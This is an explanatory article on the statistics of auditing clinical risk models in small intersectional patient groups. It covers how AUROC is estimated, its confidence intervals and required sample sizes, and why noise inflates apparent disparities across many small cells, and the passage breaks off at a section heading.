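# Auditing clinical models in small intersectional patient groups: error bars, estimation error and larger cohorts

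## What a subgroup audit measures and why its groups are small

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital data, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses, to score the risk of an outcome such as death in intensive care or readmission within 30 days. Developers measure how well the model works on a test set of patients whose outcomes are known and whose records were not used in training. A subgroup audit repeats the measurement for one kind of patient at a time, because a good average can hide a bad result for a few. Some hospitals use mortality scores to identify patients with whom a doctor should discuss end-of-life care. If the score ranks the patients in one group inaccurately, people in that group who are near death miss the conversation. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*,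 presented an audit of two such models to ten Stanford clinicians, and all ten said that subgroup performance would affect their decision to use the model.

How well does a model that predicts death in intensive care work for Black women over 70? Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) ask nearly the same question, with a cutoff of 75, in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*. The obvious way to answer it is to select the Black women over 70 from the test set and compute the model's performance on them alone. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) call this the standard approach in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. It is sound in principle, but it leaves few patients, few of whom died.

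### Counting pairs

The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve and also called the c-statistic. One can understand it without the curve. Call a patient who had the outcome an event and a patient who did not a non-event. Now form every possible pair of one event and one non-event. The model earns 1 for a pair if it gave the event the higher score, ½ if it gave both the same score, and 0 otherwise. The AUROC is the average over all pairs. With m events scored s₁ … sₘ and n non-events scored t₁ … tₙ, that is

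AUROC = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1 if sᵢ > tⱼ ; ½ if sᵢ = tⱼ ; 0 if sᵢ < tⱼ ]

which is, up to notation, the definition in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025). A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average, and one that puts every event above every non-event scores 1.

Suppose a test set holds seven Black women over 70, of whom three died. The model gave the three who died scores of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, and it gave the four survivors 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Three times four makes twelve pairs:

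| | Survivor 0.60 | Survivor 0.30 | Survivor 0.20 | Survivor 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died, 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Died, 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Died, 0.30 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

The entries add up to 9.5, so the AUROC is 9.5/12, or 0.79. The twelve pairs contain no more information than the seven patients they come from, and each patient who died appears in a third of them. The AUROC would be 7/8, or 0.88, without the woman who scored 0.30, and 5.5/8, or 0.69, without the one who scored 0.80.

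*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) points out that a single patient has no AUROC, because the measure compares pairs of patients. In a subgroup's AUROC, both patients in every pair come from that subgroup, so the figure leaves out whatever the model gains by telling one group from another. For example, suppose a model gives each patient the average death rate of her age band. Within any band all the scores tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, but across all ages the model does better than chance because older patients die more often. For this reason, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, expected AUROCs within their demographic groups to be slightly lower on average than in the full population. A subgroup AUROC slightly below the overall figure therefore doesn't prove that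 the model has a fault.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank patients well and still underestimate everyone's risk. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, a validation of an organ failure score, reports an AUROC of 0.77 for both men and women, although the score slightly overpredicted deaths among men and underpredicted them among women.

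### The true value and the estimate

The 0.79 is an estimate from seven women, and seven others would have produced a different one. An auditor wants the true value, which is the probability that the model would rank a randomly chosen patient who dies above a randomly chosen one who survives, among all the patients of this kind on whom it might be used.

Imagine drawing one test set after another from the same population and computing the estimate each time. Bias is the average of those estimates minus the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Herlihy and colleagues put the two together in the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value:

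mean squared error = bias² + variance

The pair count is unbiased in this sense, as long as the group contains at least one event and one non-event. Each pair compares a random event with a random non-event, so its expected contribution is the true AUROC. A small group therefore does not make a model look systematically worse or better than it is. The error comes from variance, which is typically inversely proportional to the number of patients and so is largest in the smallest groups.

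Separating bias from variance is useful because an auditor can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Suppose the estimate from a small group has no bias and a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0100. An estimate from a larger, related group might have a bias of 0.05 but a standard deviation of only 0.02, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0025 + 0.0004 = 0.0029. The second estimate has the lower error for the small group, even though it describes a different group. In a real audit, however, the auditor doesn't know the size of the bias.

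### How attributes multiply

A cell is a patient group defined by one combination of attributes, such as over 70, female and Black. Ibrahim and colleagues use four age bands (under 30, 31–50, 51–70 and over 70), two sexes and four ethnic groups (White, Black, Asian and Other), which makes 32 cells. Adding three categories of insurance would make 96. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, warns that combining attributes can create a very large number of subgroups, some of them very small. Using fewer, broader groups can also change an audit's result. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and Paul, 2026) examines intensive-care mortality prediction by ethnicity, gender and insurance, and concludes that verdicts on fairness can depend strongly on how finely patients are divided.

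Dividing a test set into more cells leaves fewer patients in each, on average. A test set of 5,000 patients divided into 32 cells has an average of about 156 per cell, but real patients are not spread evenly. Herlihy and colleagues use a public dataset of hospital admissions of people with diabetes, on which a model predicts readmission within 30 days. Of the 5,000 patients in their test set, 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and 6 (about 1% of those 620) are female, over 80 and Hispanic. Of the 32 cells, 8 hold fewer than 10 patients and nearly half hold fewer than 25.

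Rare outcomes shrink the useful sample further, because each pair needs a patient who had the event. Ibrahim and colleagues use two intensive-care databases: eICU, which draws on many American hospitals and yields 113,380 patients, and MIMIC-III, which yields 38,129. Only 5.51% of the eICU patients and 8.13% of the MIMIC-III patients died, and a fine-grained subgroup often has a few hundred patients or fewer. A subgroup of 300 would contain about 17 deaths at the eICU rate and 24 at the MIMIC-III rate. Matching each of 17 deaths with each of 283 survivors gives 4,811 pairs, but each death appears in one seventeenth of them. If the model moves one of the patients who died from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC falls by about 0.06.

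In the smallest groups, the AUROC may be undefined because it is computed from pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. At the MIMIC-III death rate, a group of six patients would have no deaths, and therefore no pairs, about 60% of the time.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* audits a model of 30-day mortality one attribute at a time, on a test set of 9,806 intensive-care patients. The test set includes 895 Black patients and 1,840 patients aged 80 or older, of whom 17.1% died. If age, sex and race were unrelated and half the patients were women, about 84 of the 9,806 would be Black women aged 80 or older. At the same death rate, about 14 of them would have died. These are rough estimates, but the true number is unlikely to be large enough to measure the model's performance precisely in this group.

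Even a very large dataset can contain too few events in some groups when the outcome is rare. Shortreed and colleagues predicted suicidal behaviour after 25.8 million outpatient visits by 3.1 million people. For suicide deaths within 90 days, they did not construct confidence intervals (ranges that express how uncertain an estimate is) for American Indian or Alaska Native, Black, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, because there were too few deaths. Their figures for visits to mental health specialists allow a rough count. In the test data, Black patients made about 400,000 of these visits, and 0.002% were followed by a suicide death. The other two groups made between 40,000 and 50,000 visits each, with a rate of 0.016%. That is roughly seven or eight visits followed by a suicide death in each of the three groups, although Black patients made about nine times as many visits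 as either of the others. The number of people who died may be lower still, since one person can make several visits.

### Dropping and merging

Auditors commonly leave out a cell that is too small or merge it with other small cells into a category such as "other".

Audits usually leave out small groups by setting a minimum size. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) evaluates only intersectional groups with at least 100 samples, which would exclude the roughly 84 women just estimated. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* considers only groups that make up at least 0.1% of the patients. Such thresholds reflect what the data can support, but their effect is easy to underrate because they remove many cells and hardly any patients. In the diabetes test set, a minimum of 10 patients would leave 8 cells, a quarter of the total, unaudited,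 though together they hold at most 72 people, under 1.5% of the patients.

Auditors may also be tempted to drop patients with missing data, but this group can be large. In *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, patients of unknown race or ethnicity made up 14.3% of the cohort. Of these, 14.1% died in intensive care, compared with 7.2% of all patients, so they accounted for about 28% of the cohort's intensive care deaths. The score systematically underpredicted their deaths. Among patients with a recorded race or ethnicity, the AUROC for other groups did not differ statistically significantly from that for the White group, so an audit restricted to these patients would have looked reassuring.

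Merging cells keeps the patients and lowers the variance, but it adds bias. The merged group includes pairs that no single cell contains, with the event from one cell and the non-event from another, so its figure is not the true value for any of the cells, or even an average of their values. When two cells of equal size and equal event rate are merged, half of all the pairs are mixed in this way. A merged category can also be large enough to look like a proper group. "Other or Unknown" in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* has 1,826 patients, twice as many as the Black group.

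Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) measured how much merging groups can hide in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*. They used 418,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital that records race in detail, which let them split four broad groups (White, Black, Hispanic/Latino and Asian) into 26 narrower ones, among them Chinese, Indian, Cape Verdean and Brazilian patients. For three outcomes and four performance measures, they compared the standard deviation of performance across the four broad groups with the average standard deviation across the narrower groups inside each broad one. The variation within broad groups was larger in 9 of the 12 combinations.

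Narrower groups are smaller, so noise alone would spread their results further apart. Movva and colleagues therefore cut the broad groups down at random to the average size of the narrow ones and recomputed the spread between them. The result held for the same combinations. Differences were somewhat less consistent for AUROC than for the other three measures, some of which depend directly on how common the outcome is. Data from one hospital also can't show which groups will differ elsewhere. But the result does count against the assumption behind merging groups, that patients under one label are similar enough for one number to describe them all.

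### What audits of small groups have found

In the audit by Lu and colleagues, the combination of sex, race and ethnicity seems to matter. One of their two models was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. On the cancer wards, they compared its warnings with doctors' judgement and measured its sensitivity, the share of events that the model flags. Overall, the index flagged 28 of 105 events. Among Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other", it flagged none of 13, and among women in the same group it flagged 2 of 9. There was no overall difference between the sexes, so an audit by sex alone would have missed this.

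If the true sensitivity in that cell were the same as overall, the probability of missing all 13 events would be about 2%. That would be fairly strong evidence of a gap if the cell had been chosen in advance, but Lu and colleagues looked at many groups, and some patients appear more than once because they returned to hospital. Both of their models did have lower sensitivity in this cell, which supports a real gap. The audit counts an event when a doctor said that a patient's death within a year would not be a surprise, rather than when a patient died. This could introduce a bias that adding more patients would not remove. The cancer-ward data on the index included two Black women, with one event between them, which the index missed. Lu and colleagues rightly called results from fewer than 10 patients inconclusive.

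An audit often cannot show whether a performance gap is real, even when patients are grouped by a single attribute. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of models that read heart ultrasound, the 95% confidence interval for balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on events and on non-events) spans 21.1 percentage points for white patients. For the other racial and ethnic groups it spans between 66.6 and 100 points, and a 100-point interval rules out no possible value. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports its lowest subgroup AUROC, 0.8222, for Hispanic and Latino patients, with an interval 0.1494 wide, and leaves open whether the shortfall is real.

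In one case, a result from a small sample can be checked against a larger one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* examines mortality predictions from APACHE IV, an established severity score, on the small public sample of the eICU database. In this sample, AUROC and accuracy were both higher for Black patients than for white patients, but a third measure, based on the predicted probabilities, was lower. The gap was well within the 95% confidence interval. On the full database, the quality of the predictions was quite similar for the two groups, and the remaining difference in clinical usefulness came largely from their different death rates. An auditor with only the public sample could have reported a gap in either direction, depending on the measure used.

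## How wide the interval is and which method to use

An auditor can estimate how precise a cell's AUROC will be before computing it, using the number of events, the number of non-events and a guess at the AUROC. These give the standard error, which is the typical size of the random variation in the estimate from one sample of patients to another. In the simplest method, a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Over repeated samples, about 95% of these intervals should include the true value, and the share that actually do is the method's coverage. In small cells, coverage can fall well below 95%, so an interval may be both wide and unreliable.

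### The Hanley–McNeil formula

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the best-known formula for this standard error in 1982. Write A for the true AUROC, with m events and n non-events as before. Then

variance = [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / mn

and the standard error is the square root. Q₁ is the probability that the model scores two randomly chosen events both above the same non-event. Q₂ is the probability that it scores one randomly chosen event above two non-events.

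The three terms reflect how pairs overlap. The AUROC is the average of mn pair results, each of them 1 or 0 if there are no ties. The variance of an average depends on how much each item varies and how much the items vary together. Each pair result has variance A(1 − A). Each pair also shares its non-event with m − 1 other pairs. The model ranks two pairs with the same non-event correctly with probability Q₁, compared with A² for unrelated pairs, so each of these other pairs contributes Q₁ − A². Similarly, each pair shares its event with n − 1 other pairs, which contribute Q₂ − A² each. The remaining pairs involve different patients and add nothing.

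Unless both classes are tiny, the formula is close to

variance ≈ (Q₂ − A²)/m + (Q₁ − A²)/n

The first part shrinks only with more events, and the second only with more non-events. When deaths are rare, m is small and the first part makes up nearly all of the variance. In a group where most patients had the outcome, the number of non-events would limit precision instead.

Hanley and McNeil assumed that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, which gives Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

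### A cell with 300 patients and 17 deaths

Take the earlier cell of 300 intensive-care patients and 17 deaths, and suppose the true AUROC is 0.80. Then A² is 0.64, Q₁ is 0.80/1.20 = 0.6667 and Q₂ is 1.28/1.80 = 0.7111. The bracket comes to

0.16 + 16 × 0.0267 + 282 × 0.0711 = 0.16 + 0.43 + 20.05 = 20.64

Dividing by the cell's 4,811 pairs gives a variance of 0.00429 and a standard error of 0.0655. An estimate of 0.80 would have a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.93, which is 0.26 wide. If the errors are normally distributed, the average estimation error (the absolute distance from the true value) is about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.052.

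The shared-event term accounts for 97% of this variance. Doubling the deaths to 34 lowers the standard error from 0.0655 to 0.047, but doubling the survivors to 566 lowers it only to 0.0651. Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, quote a common grading in which an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7 is poor, one between 0.8 and 0.9 is good, and one above 0.9 is excellent. About one sample in eight would give this model an AUROC below 0.7 or above 0.9.

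The exponential assumption matters more than its obscurity suggests. At an AUROC of 0.80 it implies that the scores of patients who died are four times as spread out as those of survivors. Other planning tools use a formula from Robert Newcombe. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, give it in a form that, with N for the total number of patients, is

variance = A(1 − A) [ 1 + (N/2 − 1)(1 − A)/(2 − A) + (N/2 − 1) A/(1 + A) ] / mn

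Newcombe's version is algebraically the same as the Hanley–McNeil formula with both m − 1 and n − 1 replaced by N/2 − 1. The two formulas agree when there are as many events as non-events, but differ when events are rare. For the 300 patients, Newcombe's version gives a standard error of 0.055 and an interval width of 0.22.

| Patients | Deaths | Standard error (Hanley–McNeil) | 95% width (Hanley–McNeil) | Average estimation error | 95% width (Newcombe) |
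|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.1107 | 0.43 | 0.088 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 17 | 0.0655 | 0.26 | 0.052 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 0.0364 | 0.14 | 0.029 | 0.12 |
| 3,000 | 165 | 0.0210 | 0.08 | 0.017 | 0.07 |

Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how widely the scores of the patients who died are spread. If the model ranks some deaths near the top and others near the bottom, the estimated AUROC depends heavily on which 17 deaths the sample contains. Shu and Zou derive a variance for normally distributed scores that allows the two classes to differ in spread. For the 300 patients, with the AUROC and counts unchanged, their formula gives a standard error of 0.054 if the spreads are equal, 0.069 if the scores of those who died are twice as spread out as the survivors' scores, and 0.036 if the reverse is true.

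An auditor who has the scores can estimate the variance from them with the DeLong method, described below. For an auditor without the scores, the Hanley–McNeil figure is the more cautious of the two when the outcome is rare. But Shu and Zou note that the exponential model behind it can also underestimate the sample a study needs.

### How many patients a useful answer takes

These formulas can also be used to find the sample size needed for a chosen precision. An interval width of 0.10 requires a standard error of 0.10/3.92, or 0.0255. With a true AUROC of 0.80 and a death rate of 5.51%, that takes about 2,030 patients and 112 deaths under the Hanley–McNeil formula, or about 1,450 patients and 80 deaths under Newcombe's. Halving the width to 0.05 takes roughly four times as many patients with either formula.

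Detecting a gap is harder than obtaining a fairly narrow interval. If the comparison group is so large that its own error is negligible, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.8 standard errors (80% power). For a gap of 0.05, the standard error must therefore be 0.018. That takes about 4,100 patients and 228 deaths if the small group's true AUROC is 0.80, and about 4,700 patients and 259 deaths if it is 0.75. With the cell of 300, the test would detect a gap of 0.05 only about 12% of the time, and the gap would have to be 0.18 for 80% power. These figures are for one cell chosen in advance, and an audit that compares many cells at once needs more patients.

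Researchers often instead use a rule of thumb of at least 100 events and 100 non-events. With 100 of each and an AUROC of 0.80, the interval is 0.12 wide. At the eICU death rate, 100 deaths come with about 1,715 survivors, which narrows the interval to 0.11. With those numbers, the width is 0.12 for an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.08 for an AUROC of 0.90. The rule is a reasonable rough guide for measuring ranking performance, but a sample that only just meets it is too small to reliably separate an AUROC of 0.75 from one of 0.80.

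In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) object that the rule ignores the model and the clinical setting, and that precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed. They replace it with separate calculations for four performance measures. For the AUROC, they use Newcombe's formula and recommend an interval no wider than 0.10. The ratio of observed to expected events and the calibration slope both measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. The slope is below 1 when predictions are too extreme. The fourth measure, net benefit, weighs the gain from treating the right patients against the harm of treating the wrong ones.

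Their worked example is a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with covid-19, with an event rate of 43% and an expected AUROC of 0.77. Estimating the AUROC requires 347 patients, including 149 events, and estimating the calibration slope requires 949 patients, including 408 events, so the study needs at least 949 patients. The rule of thumb would require only 233, and at that size Newcombe's formula gives an AUROC interval 0.12 wide. A cell can therefore be large enough to assess how well a model ranks patients but too small to assess whether its risk estimates are right.

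The comparison also shows that the number of events alone doesn't determine the width of the AUROC interval. For the same width, the same formula requires 149 events in the covid-19 study and about 80 in the intensive-care cell, because the cell has about 17 survivors for each death, while the study has barely more than one non-event for each event.

Most auditors are given a test set and cannot choose its size. Riley and colleagues point out that the same calculations can then estimate how precise the results from an existing dataset will be, which helps researchers decide whether the dataset is worth paying for. They released their method as a package for the statistical programs R and Stata. Grolleau and colleagues offer a free web tool that raises the sample size one patient at a time until the standard error is small enough.

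### Planning for bad luck

A sample size calculated from the average interval width has about a 50% chance of meeting the target width, according to Shu and Zou, who call this probability the assurance. In small cells, differences in the number of deaths are enough to make the width vary a lot. A sample of 300 patients at a death rate of 5.51% will contain between 10 and 23 deaths more than 90% of the time, and the Hanley–McNeil width is 0.33 with 10 deaths and 0.22 with 23. Raising the assurance to 90% for a width of 0.10 increases the required sample from about 2,030 patients to about 2,280, even if only the number of deaths varies.

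Nobody knows the true AUROC or event rate in advance. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, extend the method of Riley and colleagues to account for this uncertainty. They describe current knowledge of the model's performance with a probability distribution instead of a single guess. A computer draws possible true values from the distribution, simulates a validation study of a given size, records the width of its interval, and repeats this many times. The planner can then choose the smallest study whose average interval width meets the target, or the smallest with a high chance of meeting it, such as 90%. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying such targets within minority subgroups as a fairness requirement. For a small subgroup, requiring a high chance seems better than relying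 on the average, because an interval that is too wide may leave the audit with no usable answer.

Sample size can also be chosen to keep the lower limit of the interval above a set value, which suits the question of whether a model is at least acceptable for a group. Shu and Zou do this for a heart-scan analysis that detects poor blood supply to the heart muscle, with an assumed AUROC of 0.92. With 50 patients, the size of the original study, there was a 53% chance that the lower limit would reach 0.80. An 80% chance needs 93 patients and a 90% chance needs 125. For the intensive-care cell, the same approach with the Hanley–McNeil variance shows that about 1,400 patients and 77 deaths give an 80% chance that the lower limit exceeds 0.70, if the true AUROC is 0.80. That is about a third of the number needed to detect a gap of 0.05.

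### Computing the interval from the data

Once the scores are in hand, the usual method is the one that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988. It assumes no particular distribution. For each event, compute the share of non-events that it outranks. For each non-event, compute the share of events that outrank it. Ties count half in both. The AUROC is the average of either set of shares, and its estimated variance is

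variance of the events' shares / m + variance of the non-events' shares / n

where each variance is the usual sample variance, with m − 1 or n − 1 in the denominator.

The earlier example of seven women over 70, three of whom died, shows the steps. The proportions of survivors ranked below each woman who died are 1, 0.75 and 0.625. The proportions of women who died ranked above each survivor are 0.33, 0.83, 1 and 1. Both sets average 0.79. The first set has a variance of 0.0365, or 0.0122 after dividing by 3, and the second has a variance of 0.0995, or 0.0249 after dividing by 4. These sum to 0.0370, and the square root gives a standard error of 0.19. The interval runs from 0.41 to 1.17, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

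The standard fix is to compute the interval on the logit scale. The logit of A is the logarithm of A/(1 − A). It can take any value, and the interval's limits always fall between 0 and 1 when converted back. The standard error on this scale is the original standard error divided by A(1 − A). For the seven women, the interval becomes 0.28 to 0.97. For the cell of 300, it becomes 0.64 to 0.90, which is lower than the original 0.67 to 0.93 but about as wide.

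The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. A program draws patients from the cell at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the cell, so some patients can appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the model's AUROC on this sample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap adjusts these two cut-offs based on how many resampled values fall below the original estimate and how skewed the estimates are when each patient is left out in turn.

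If one resamples the deaths and the survivors separately, the seven women allow only 6,912 ordered resamples, few enough to work out both bootstrap intervals exactly:

| Method | 95% interval for the seven women |
|---|---|
| Hanley–McNeil | 0.42 to 1.17 |
| DeLong | 0.41 to 1.17 |
| DeLong on the logit scale | 0.28 to 0.97 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.42 to 1.00 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.25 to 1.00 |

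The choice of method changes the lower limit by 0.17, but with only three deaths, every interval includes values that would indicate a useless model and values that would indicate an excellent one.

### What breaks in very small cells

These methods fail worst when the model ranks patients perfectly. If every patient who died scored higher than every survivor, the AUROC is 1, all of DeLong's shares equal 1, and the estimated variance is zero. The Hanley–McNeil formula also gives zero when A is 1. A logit transform doesn't help, because the logit of 1 is infinite. Every bootstrap resample repeats the perfect ranking, so the percentile interval runs from 1 to 1, and the BCa correction requires dividing zero by zero. Software may therefore print an AUROC of 1.00 with no visible uncertainty for a cell with two deaths.

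The approach behind the Wilson interval for simple proportions avoids this problem. It calculates the standard error at each possible true value, rather than at the estimate, and keeps the values that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the estimate. For example, if a model ranks all 3 deaths in a cell above all 50 survivors, the lower limit using the Hanley–McNeil variance is about 0.65. This figure is rough because it relies on a normal approximation with only three events, but it reflects the uncertainty far better than an interval of 1.00 to 1.00.

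When a cell has only one event, DeLong's method can't produce an interval because it divides by the number of events minus one, which is zero.

The ordinary bootstrap can produce resamples with no deaths, for which AUROC cannot be calculated. This happens in about 5% of resamples when 3 of 53 patients died, and in about 37% when only one died. The stratified bootstrap avoids this by resampling events and non-events separately, but it understates uncertainty when there are few deaths. With one death, every resample contains that same death, so the variance from sampling deaths, normally the largest part, is estimated as zero. With three deaths, the bootstrap estimate of that part is only two thirds of DeLong's, because resampling in effect divides by m, the number of deaths, while DeLong's method divides by m − 1.

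Yan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of a radiomics-clinical combined model*, published a table in which most of this is visible. Their model uses scans and clinical data to predict whether chemotherapy has cleared breast cancer from the lymph nodes in the armpit. The groups are tumour types, named for the receptors the tumour carries, but the arithmetic is that of any patient group. These are the results in the validation set, with intervals from a stratified bootstrap:

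| Tumour type | Patients | AUROC | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminal A | 8 | 0.688 | 0.312–0.938 | 0.63 |
| Luminal B | 58 | 0.667 | 0.523–0.796 | 0.27 |
| HER2+/HR+ | 26 | 0.714 | 0.515–0.882 | 0.37 |
| HER2+/HR− | 6 | not estimable | – | – |
| Triple-negative | 18 | 0.651 | 0.408–0.857 | 0.45 |
| All patients | 116 | 0.703 | 0.610–0.792 | 0.18 |

These groups give more precise estimates than a mortality cell of the same size, because their outcome is more common than death, occurring in 43% of the validation patients. Even so, the interval for the eight luminal A patients runs from 0.31 to 0.94 (5/16 to 15/16), almost two thirds of the scale. The estimate, 0.688, is 11/16, which implies that four patients had the outcome and four did not, since only that split gives sixteen pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. For the same counts, the Hanley–McNeil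 variance on the logit scale gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.93. This is slightly wider than the published interval, as expected if the stratified bootstrap understates the variance.

Yan and colleagues report that the model performed best in the HER2+/HR+ group and was least discriminative in the triple-negative group, with moderate heterogeneity between types. The two estimates differ by 0.063. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the standard error of that difference is about 0.15, so the data provide almost no evidence about which group the model works better for. Yan and colleagues do call these results exploratory.

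### How often the intervals are right

Evidence on coverage comes from simulations, in which the researcher knows the true AUROC and can count how often the interval includes it. Shu and Zou tested DeLong's variance on the logit scale with 10,000 simulated datasets per setting. Coverage was close to 95% in every setting, including one with 63 people. However, the scores were normally distributed, and there were at most two people without the disease for each person with it. The sample of 63 therefore had at least 21 events, more than the cell of 300 has. The result supports using the method in cells with about 20 events, but it doesn't show how well the method works with five.

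In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth distribution to the real outputs of each of 19 models on each of 12 image classification tasks, and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew thousands of samples from it at each of several sizes and computed bootstrap intervals. For the AUROC, the median coverage of the percentile interval reached 92.5% at about 25 images. The shortfall from 95% usually halves when the sample size doubles. If that holds here, extrapolating gives coverage of about 89% at 10 images, 94% at 50 and 94.4% at 100. The intervals narrowed much more slowly than coverage improved, and at 1,000 images the typical AUROC interval was still wider than 0.05.

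In five of the six two-class tasks, the smaller class made up at least 29% of the images, so a sample of 25 images held about seven or more of each class. At the eICU death rate, it takes about 130 patients to find seven deaths, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a result for 25 images holds for 25 patients.

André and colleagues traced most of the severe failures in classification to unbalanced data. The clearest cases concern accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly. In a skin-lesion task where only 2% of images belonged to the smaller class, the percentile interval for accuracy had coverage between 57% and 69% for seven of the models at a sample size of 50. Each of these models was right about 98% of the time, so it had a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 images. When that happens, every resample is also perfect and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.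 The AUROC interval shrinks to a point in the same way when a model ranks every positive case in a cell above every negative one, but André and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

For the AUROC, the BCa bootstrap had slightly better coverage than the percentile bootstrap. André and colleagues still consider the percentile method the most robust across measures, because BCa can fail badly for some of them, such as the median. The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the percentile limits around the estimate, was almost always the worst. They tested only bootstrap intervals for the AUROC, so their results can't be used to compare these methods with DeLong's.

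The evidence favours DeLong's variance on the logit scale as the default for cells with about 20 or more events. With fewer events, it is still reasonable unless the ranking is perfect, and a BCa interval is a useful check. If the two intervals differ noticeably, the cell is probably too small to trust either, and reporting the wider one is safer. None of the evidence above shows that any of these methods reaches its stated coverage with two or three events.

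An auditor can check how often an interval includes the true AUROC by running a simulation with the cell's own counts. For a hospital cell with 6 deaths and 94 survivors, the auditor would generate that many scores from plausible distributions with a known AUROC, compute the interval, and count how often it includes that value over several thousand repetitions. Trying more than one distribution is worthwhile because the spread of scores among the patients who died matters so much. Banks have a similar problem, since a portfolio of up to 1,000 borrowers may produce fewer than 20 defaults in a year. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) examined intervals for such portfolios by simulating scores with a known AUROC and checking the results against an exact test.

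### Several scans or visits from one patient

All of these methods assume that each row of data is an independent patient. Medical datasets often violate this assumption because one person may have several scans, or several visits as in the suicide-risk data of Shortreed and colleagues. André and colleagues warn that ignoring this repetition generally makes intervals too narrow. They say the size of the effect depends on many factors and leave it to a separate study.

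Suppose each of the 300 patients in the running example has four scans, and the analyst treats the scans as 1,200 separate patients with 68 deaths. The Hanley–McNeil width falls from 0.26 to 0.13. If the model gives each patient the same score on all four scans, the extra scans add no information and the correct width is still 0.26.

Usually the scans agree only in part. A standard approximation divides the number of rows by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of rows per patient and ρ is the correlation between rows from the same patient. For the AUROC, the relevant correlation is that of DeLong's shares. With four scans and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, and the 68 scans from patients who died are worth about 27 independent ones. The width is then about 0.20. The extra scans do help, but much less than the row count suggests. (Artificial patients from a generator raise a related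 problem, because making more of them adds no real ones.)

The simplest remedy is to keep one scan per patient, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the first scan after admission. This discards data but makes the ordinary formulas valid again. To keep all the scans, an auditor can bootstrap patients instead of rows by drawing patients with replacement, including every scan of each patient drawn, and computing the AUROC on each resample. This also keeps a patient's rows together when some are events and others are not, as when only the last of several visits precedes a suicide attempt. The interval's precision then depends mainly on how many different patients had an event, which in a small cell can be far fewer than the number of events in the data.

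## Telling a real gap from noise across many groups

Suppose a model has the same true AUROC, 0.80, in all 32 cells of an audit, and each cell matches the running example, with 300 patients, 17 deaths and a standard error of 0.0655. On average, the lowest of 32 independent estimates is about 2.07 standard errors below the true value, and the highest is the same distance above it. The reported AUROCs would typically range from about 0.66 to 0.94, and a reader would conclude that the model is poor for one group and excellent for another.

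Confidence intervals only partly protect against this mistake. Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so on average 1.6 of the 32 intervals miss. If the cells are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

The more finely an auditor divides the same patients, the larger the gap that noise alone produces. Take the 9,600 patients in this example and divide them into equal cells, with a true AUROC of 0.80 in every cell:

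| Division | Cells | Patients per cell | Standard error | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 4,800 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| Age | 4 | 2,400 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| Age and sex | 8 | 1,200 | 0.033 | 0.09 |
| Age, sex and ethnicity | 32 | 300 | 0.066 | 0.27 |

An intersectional audit will therefore tend to report larger disparities than an audit by sex, even for a model that works equally well for everyone. In real data, the groups also differ in size, and the smallest ones usually have both the best and the worst scores.

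### Correcting the spread

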